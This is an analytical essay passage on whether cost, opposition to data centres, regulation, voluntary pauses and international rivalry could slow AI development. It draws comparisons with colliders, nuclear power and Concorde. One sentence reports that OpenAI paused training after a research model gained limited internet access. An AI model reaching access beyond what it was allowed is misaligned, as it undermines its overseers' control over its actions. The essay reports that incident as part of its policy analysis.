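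Particle physics is a better example of cost ending a long trend. Between 1932 and 1976, the energy of the strongest particle beams rose about 500,000-fold, from about a million electronvolts to 500 billion. In the fifty years since, it has risen only about 14-fold. Physicists made up for part of the slowdown by colliding two beams head-on, which puts far more of the energy to use. But in 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, which would have reached about three times the energy of today's largest machine. The government had already spent about $2 billion, and the estimated total cost had risen from $4.4 billion to more than $11 billion.

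Engineers knew how to build that collider, but Congress decided it was not worth the price. If size stops AI, a refusal to pay is also a more plausible cause than an inability to organise the work. The record suggests that people stop paying when costs keep rising and the benefits seem remote. There is no sign in the record that a project several times larger than today's AI industry would be impossible to organise, especially since competing companies can build most of it without a central plan, as they did with the railways.

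### Opposition to data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in American towns and counties decided 41 ballot measures on data centres, and the side that wanted limits won 40 of them. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 27 measures that passed and 13 pro-industry ones that failed. The 27 include five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, but also two statements with no legal force. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, and 71% of respondents in an October poll there favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*.

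Heatmap News found that developers also cancelled at least $260 billion of data centre investment in the first nine months of 2026 after sustained local opposition, about half of it in the third quarter. They cancelled about half the projects that met such opposition this year, and roughly $1 trillion of investment now faces it. The true total is probably higher, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned cost.

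Other counts differ because they measure different things. Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026) reports that the climate company Relae found 16 projects stopped by opposition in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) includes delays as well as cancellations and lists at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion for the first quarter. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the same group counted only 45 projects worth $68 billion for the second quarter. By this measure, opposition fell in the spring.

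State governments have also begun to act. Maine's legislature approved a statewide moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. In July, New York became the first state to impose one, halting new data centres that need more than 50 megawatts, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). ABC News reports that the moratorium lasts up to a year. A stricter, longer-lasting law is now on its way to the governor, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026).

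Texas, which has courted the industry, ordered an audit of all data centres waiting to connect to its main grid. *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause on data centers* (Walton, 2026) reports that the grid operator then postponed its review of applications. About 300 large projects could face delays, but *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (KERA News, 2026) adds that the order does not cover many others. The 474 gigawatts of requests are nearly four times what JP Morgan expects companies to build by 2030, so companies would never have built most of these projects anyway. They probably would not have built some of the cancelled projects either, and a developer turned away from one town may build in another.

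The effect on AI depends on whether opposition removes a fixed share of computation or stops its growth. If opponents permanently block a share s of the computation that companies would otherwise have, and computation still grows g-fold a year, the delay in reaching any given level is

delay in years = log(1/(1 − s)) ÷ log(g)

At the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, losing a quarter of all computation would mean a delay of about four months, losing half would mean nine months, and losing 90% would mean two and a half years. Large projects totalling more than 12 gigawatts had applied to connect to New York's grid. Even if all of them were data centres that nobody would build elsewhere, they would be about a tenth of JP Morgan's projection, and losing them would mean a delay of about six weeks.

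A worldwide freeze on power for AI would have a much larger effect. Computation could then grow only as chips became more energy-efficient. At the historical pace, a tenfold gain in efficiency takes nine years, and silicon has room for only about two more such gains. But the freeze would not directly stop improvements to the software that runs on existing chips. Opposition to data centres could therefore cap the chip production loop while the software loop continued, although a lack of experiments might slow research.

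The present opposition is unlikely to lead to a freeze that broad. Trapnell lists water, electricity, land, noise and pressure on local utilities as voters' main worries. Companies could address many of these by paying for their own power stations, building in remote places or moving abroad. They would find it harder to placate people who oppose AI itself. The two kinds of opposition may be merging, since Data Center Watch finds that national groups have joined campaigns that began locally.

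### Regulation of models and research

Governments can also regulate AI models directly. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission examine general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. A company with $100 billion in yearly revenue would risk a $3 billion fine, less than many data centres cost, but losing the European market would do it much more harm.

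But these powers may not apply to a self-improvement loop inside a company. The Commission has asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, but some lawyers argue that a research exemption covers such testing, as The Next Web reported in October. A company could in principle keep a model out of Europe and still use it to develop its successor.

Conversely, companies may be able to automate AI research but still have people do it, because of regulation or slow adoption. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between the ability to automate research and actual automation in their definitions. They also expect that political and regulatory constraints could substantially slow AI's deployment even if the technical conditions for self-sustaining acceleration hold.

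### What voluntary pauses achieve

AI companies have begun to slow themselves down. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training by trial and error. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

In November, Anthropic announced a delay in training its next model, ABC News reports. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the company postponed pretraining, the first pass through a huge body of data, by at least six weeks to improve security and the quality of the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. No incident prompted the delay. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where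 American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, attributes this mainly to Anthropic's continuing research and development. Its researchers can keep testing ideas and use what they find in the postponed run, so the company starts the run later but with better methods. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low, but even if the true figure were twice as high, the company would lose less than a week of progress.

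Amodei also proposes a waiting period after each major advance, during which a company could not use its new model to improve later ones. He suggests that the law require 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic will try 14 days voluntarily. The AI Futures Project modelled both, generously assuming that the wait applied to every improvement, however small. It assumed that the longer wait would take effect in January 2027.

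| Measure | Median delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Median delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Waiting periods for new AI models may delay superintelligence by less than their combined length. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of AI would be enough to reach a critical level of capability, so 60-day waits would total 360 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model and estimated that 60-day waits would delay superintelligence by about a third of that total, and 14-day waits by 37 days. The delay is shorter than the total because researchers keep working during each wait with the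 best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

All these figures come from one group's model, which predicts very fast progress. If AI research depends more on new chips than the model assumes, waiting periods might matter even less, because companies would spend much of the time waiting for hardware anyway.

Lifland would rather see limits on the computation companies use for AI research. A fixed limit could hold progress back for much longer if more AI labour can't make up for fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates conflict on whether it can.

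### Whether rivalry turns every limit into a delay

The usual objection to any social ceiling is that if one company or country stops, its rivals will continue. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. According to Fudan University's summary, a report by an AI laboratory concluded that a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. The report therefore recommends a pause only if laboratories in several countries stop together and can verify that the others have stopped.

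This objection is strong against a pause by one company, but weaker against a pause by a whole country. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese companies kept their present pace, a pause by every American company would delay each further advance in the most capable AI by at most about a year. But companies that are behind learn from those ahead, and Chinese companies have less access to the best chips, so they might slow down once nobody was ahead of them.

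If AGI requires five more orders of magnitude of effective compute than the leader has, and the leader gains one a year, AGI would arrive in five years. Suppose the leader stops now, and its rival is one order of magnitude behind and grows threefold a year. The rival has six orders of magnitude to cover, which would take more than twelve years. In this example, rivalry turns the limit into a delay of more than seven years, which is longer than the original wait.

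A limit would last only if the rivals agreed to it. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down. They write that the world lacks those tools and that each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, OpenAI responded that AI may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to control the pace.

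Governments have done much less than this. Amodei credits the White House with steps towards a hotline that the US and China could use to report AI incidents to each other, and with an accord that encourages companies to admit independent evaluators. These measures could make a later agreement easier to monitor, but they do not limit how fast anyone builds AI.

The most detailed proposal for such a limit comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict both the size of training runs and dangerous research, with extensive verification because the two sides do not trust each other. The restriction on research matters because a limit on computation alone becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples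 each year, then after about two years a training run of the permitted size can achieve what once required about ten times as much computation.

Even these proposals aim only for a delay. Scher and colleagues would keep the restrictions until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks, and the AI Futures Project wants to postpone superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A delay with no fixed end could still last for generations if nobody found a way to make the technology safe.

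Past attempts to limit dangerous weapons have had mixed results. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran a huge programme to make them. But the United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere in 1963, and the world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000. Nobody has tested a bomb larger than the one the Soviet Union exploded in 1961, although bigger ones are physically possible. Such bombs had little military use, so neither country gave up much by stopping. Better AI would be useful for almost everything, so holding back would mean giving up far more.

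International rivalry does not always overcome domestic opposition. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom* argues that governments tend to override domestic objections once they treat an issue as a matter of national security, as they overrode civil liberties in the war on terror. But attempts to treat COVID-19 as a security matter failed in some places, including parts of the United States, because people cared more about the economy. Data centres may be a similar case, since American voters reject them even though politicians speak of a race with China.

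### Nuclear power and supersonic airliners

Some technologies, such as nuclear power, have stopped far below what physics allows. Splitting a kilogram of uranium-235 releases about three million times as much energy as burning a kilogram of coal. In the early 1970s, American officials expected the United States to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but it ended up with about 100. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity peaked at over 17% in the 1990s and has since fallen to about 9%.

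Public fear after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 only partly explains the low American figure. Utilities there were already cancelling reactor orders in the mid-1970s, as demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected and construction became more expensive. Stricter safety rules added to the cost, and coal and gas could supply the same electricity. France chose differently and got most of its electricity from reactors within about two decades, so the American figure was not a technical limit.

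Supersonic airliners are a better test of the argument from rivalry. In the 1960s, Britain and France jointly raced the Soviet Union and the United States to build one. Congress ended funding for the American aircraft in 1971, and the Soviet one carried passengers for less than a year. The British and French airliner, Concorde, flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 entered airline service. It used about three times as much fuel per passenger as a large ordinary jet, and many countries banned supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Today's airliners fly no faster than those of the 1960s, although experimental aircraft had passed six times the speed of sound by 1967.

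National rivalry got Concorde built but was not enough to make it widely used. Slower aircraft were an acceptable substitute for every country, and falling behind in passenger speed did not threaten anyone's security. The same rivalry produced military aircraft that flew much faster, because speed was worth the price for military purposes.

AI differs from both technologies in ways that make a similar stop less likely. Reactors became more expensive to build in the United States, whereas the cost of running AI of a given quality has fallen many times over. A country can keep reactors out by banning them, but its people could still use AI from data centres abroad. Unlike a supersonic airliner, AI helps its developers design the next version, even if nobody else buys it. AI also has obvious military uses, so governments have a reason to pay for it even if customers do not.

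Societies might restrict AI more tightly than they restricted nuclear power or aviation, for two reasons. Many AI researchers fear that their own products could do far more damage than a reactor or an airliner can, so a serious AI accident could provoke a much stronger reaction than Chernobyl did. The most advanced chips also depend on very few suppliers, including a single maker of EUV machines, and a handful of governments could restrict those suppliers far more easily than they could have restricted aircraft factories.

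The closest parallel in AI may be an industry that stops at a level customers find useful enough. If models that do most office tasks under supervision satisfied nearly all customers, few would pay ten times more for the next generation, much as few passengers paid more to cross the Atlantic in half the time. Demand would then set a ceiling, which could lie below AGI only if the remaining steps to AGI were expensive and added little value along the way. That seems unlikely for a system that could replace highly paid workers.

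### Slow adoption as the normal pattern

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a less dramatic reason to expect slow change. They distinguish four stages: inventing new AI methods, developing products, first using those products, and spreading them through the economy as organisations and laws adapt. Invention can become much faster without speeding up the last stage, which depends on how fast people and institutions change. Genewein and colleagues treat this view as a serious alternative to their own scenarios, one in which AI has no more impact than the internet or smartphones and arrives slowly enough for societies to adjust.

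Electricity is one of Narayanan and Kapoor's main examples. Power stations opened in the 1880s, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, and did not pass half until around 1920. At first, owners replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, which also meant retraining workers and reorganising production.

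Where mistakes are dangerous, adoption is slower still. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that missed two-thirds of cases. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to test new systems slowly, and regulators often require them to. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of important decisions for the same reasons, and to spend more and more of their work time supervising AI.

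Their comparison has a weakness, since a factory had to buy motors and rewire its building, while a company can start using a new AI model the day it appears. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that counting users exaggerates adoption, because many people use AI for only a small part of their working time. The executives' reports that AI had made no difference to their firms' productivity support this reply. But past experience may be a poor guide if AI, unlike electric motors, becomes able to do the reorganising itself, by redesigning a firm's procedures and training its staff.

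The argument is also weakest for AI research, the activity that matters most here. This research takes place in a few companies that build the AI tools themselves, know the tools' faults and face few safety rules about using them internally. At Anthropic, AI came to write most of the code in little over a year. A self-improvement loop could therefore run quickly inside such companies while hospitals, courts and factories changed very little.

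Slow adoption can still slow AI self-improvement by limiting the revenue that funds it. Suppose AI could double the output of any firm that fully reorganised around it. If firms that produce 5% of the economy's output had done so, total output would rise by only 5%, and AI companies could collect at most part of that. If AGI takes five more orders of magnitude of compute, its developers will probably need many years of growing revenue from customers who change as slowly as factory owners did when they adopted electricity around 1900.
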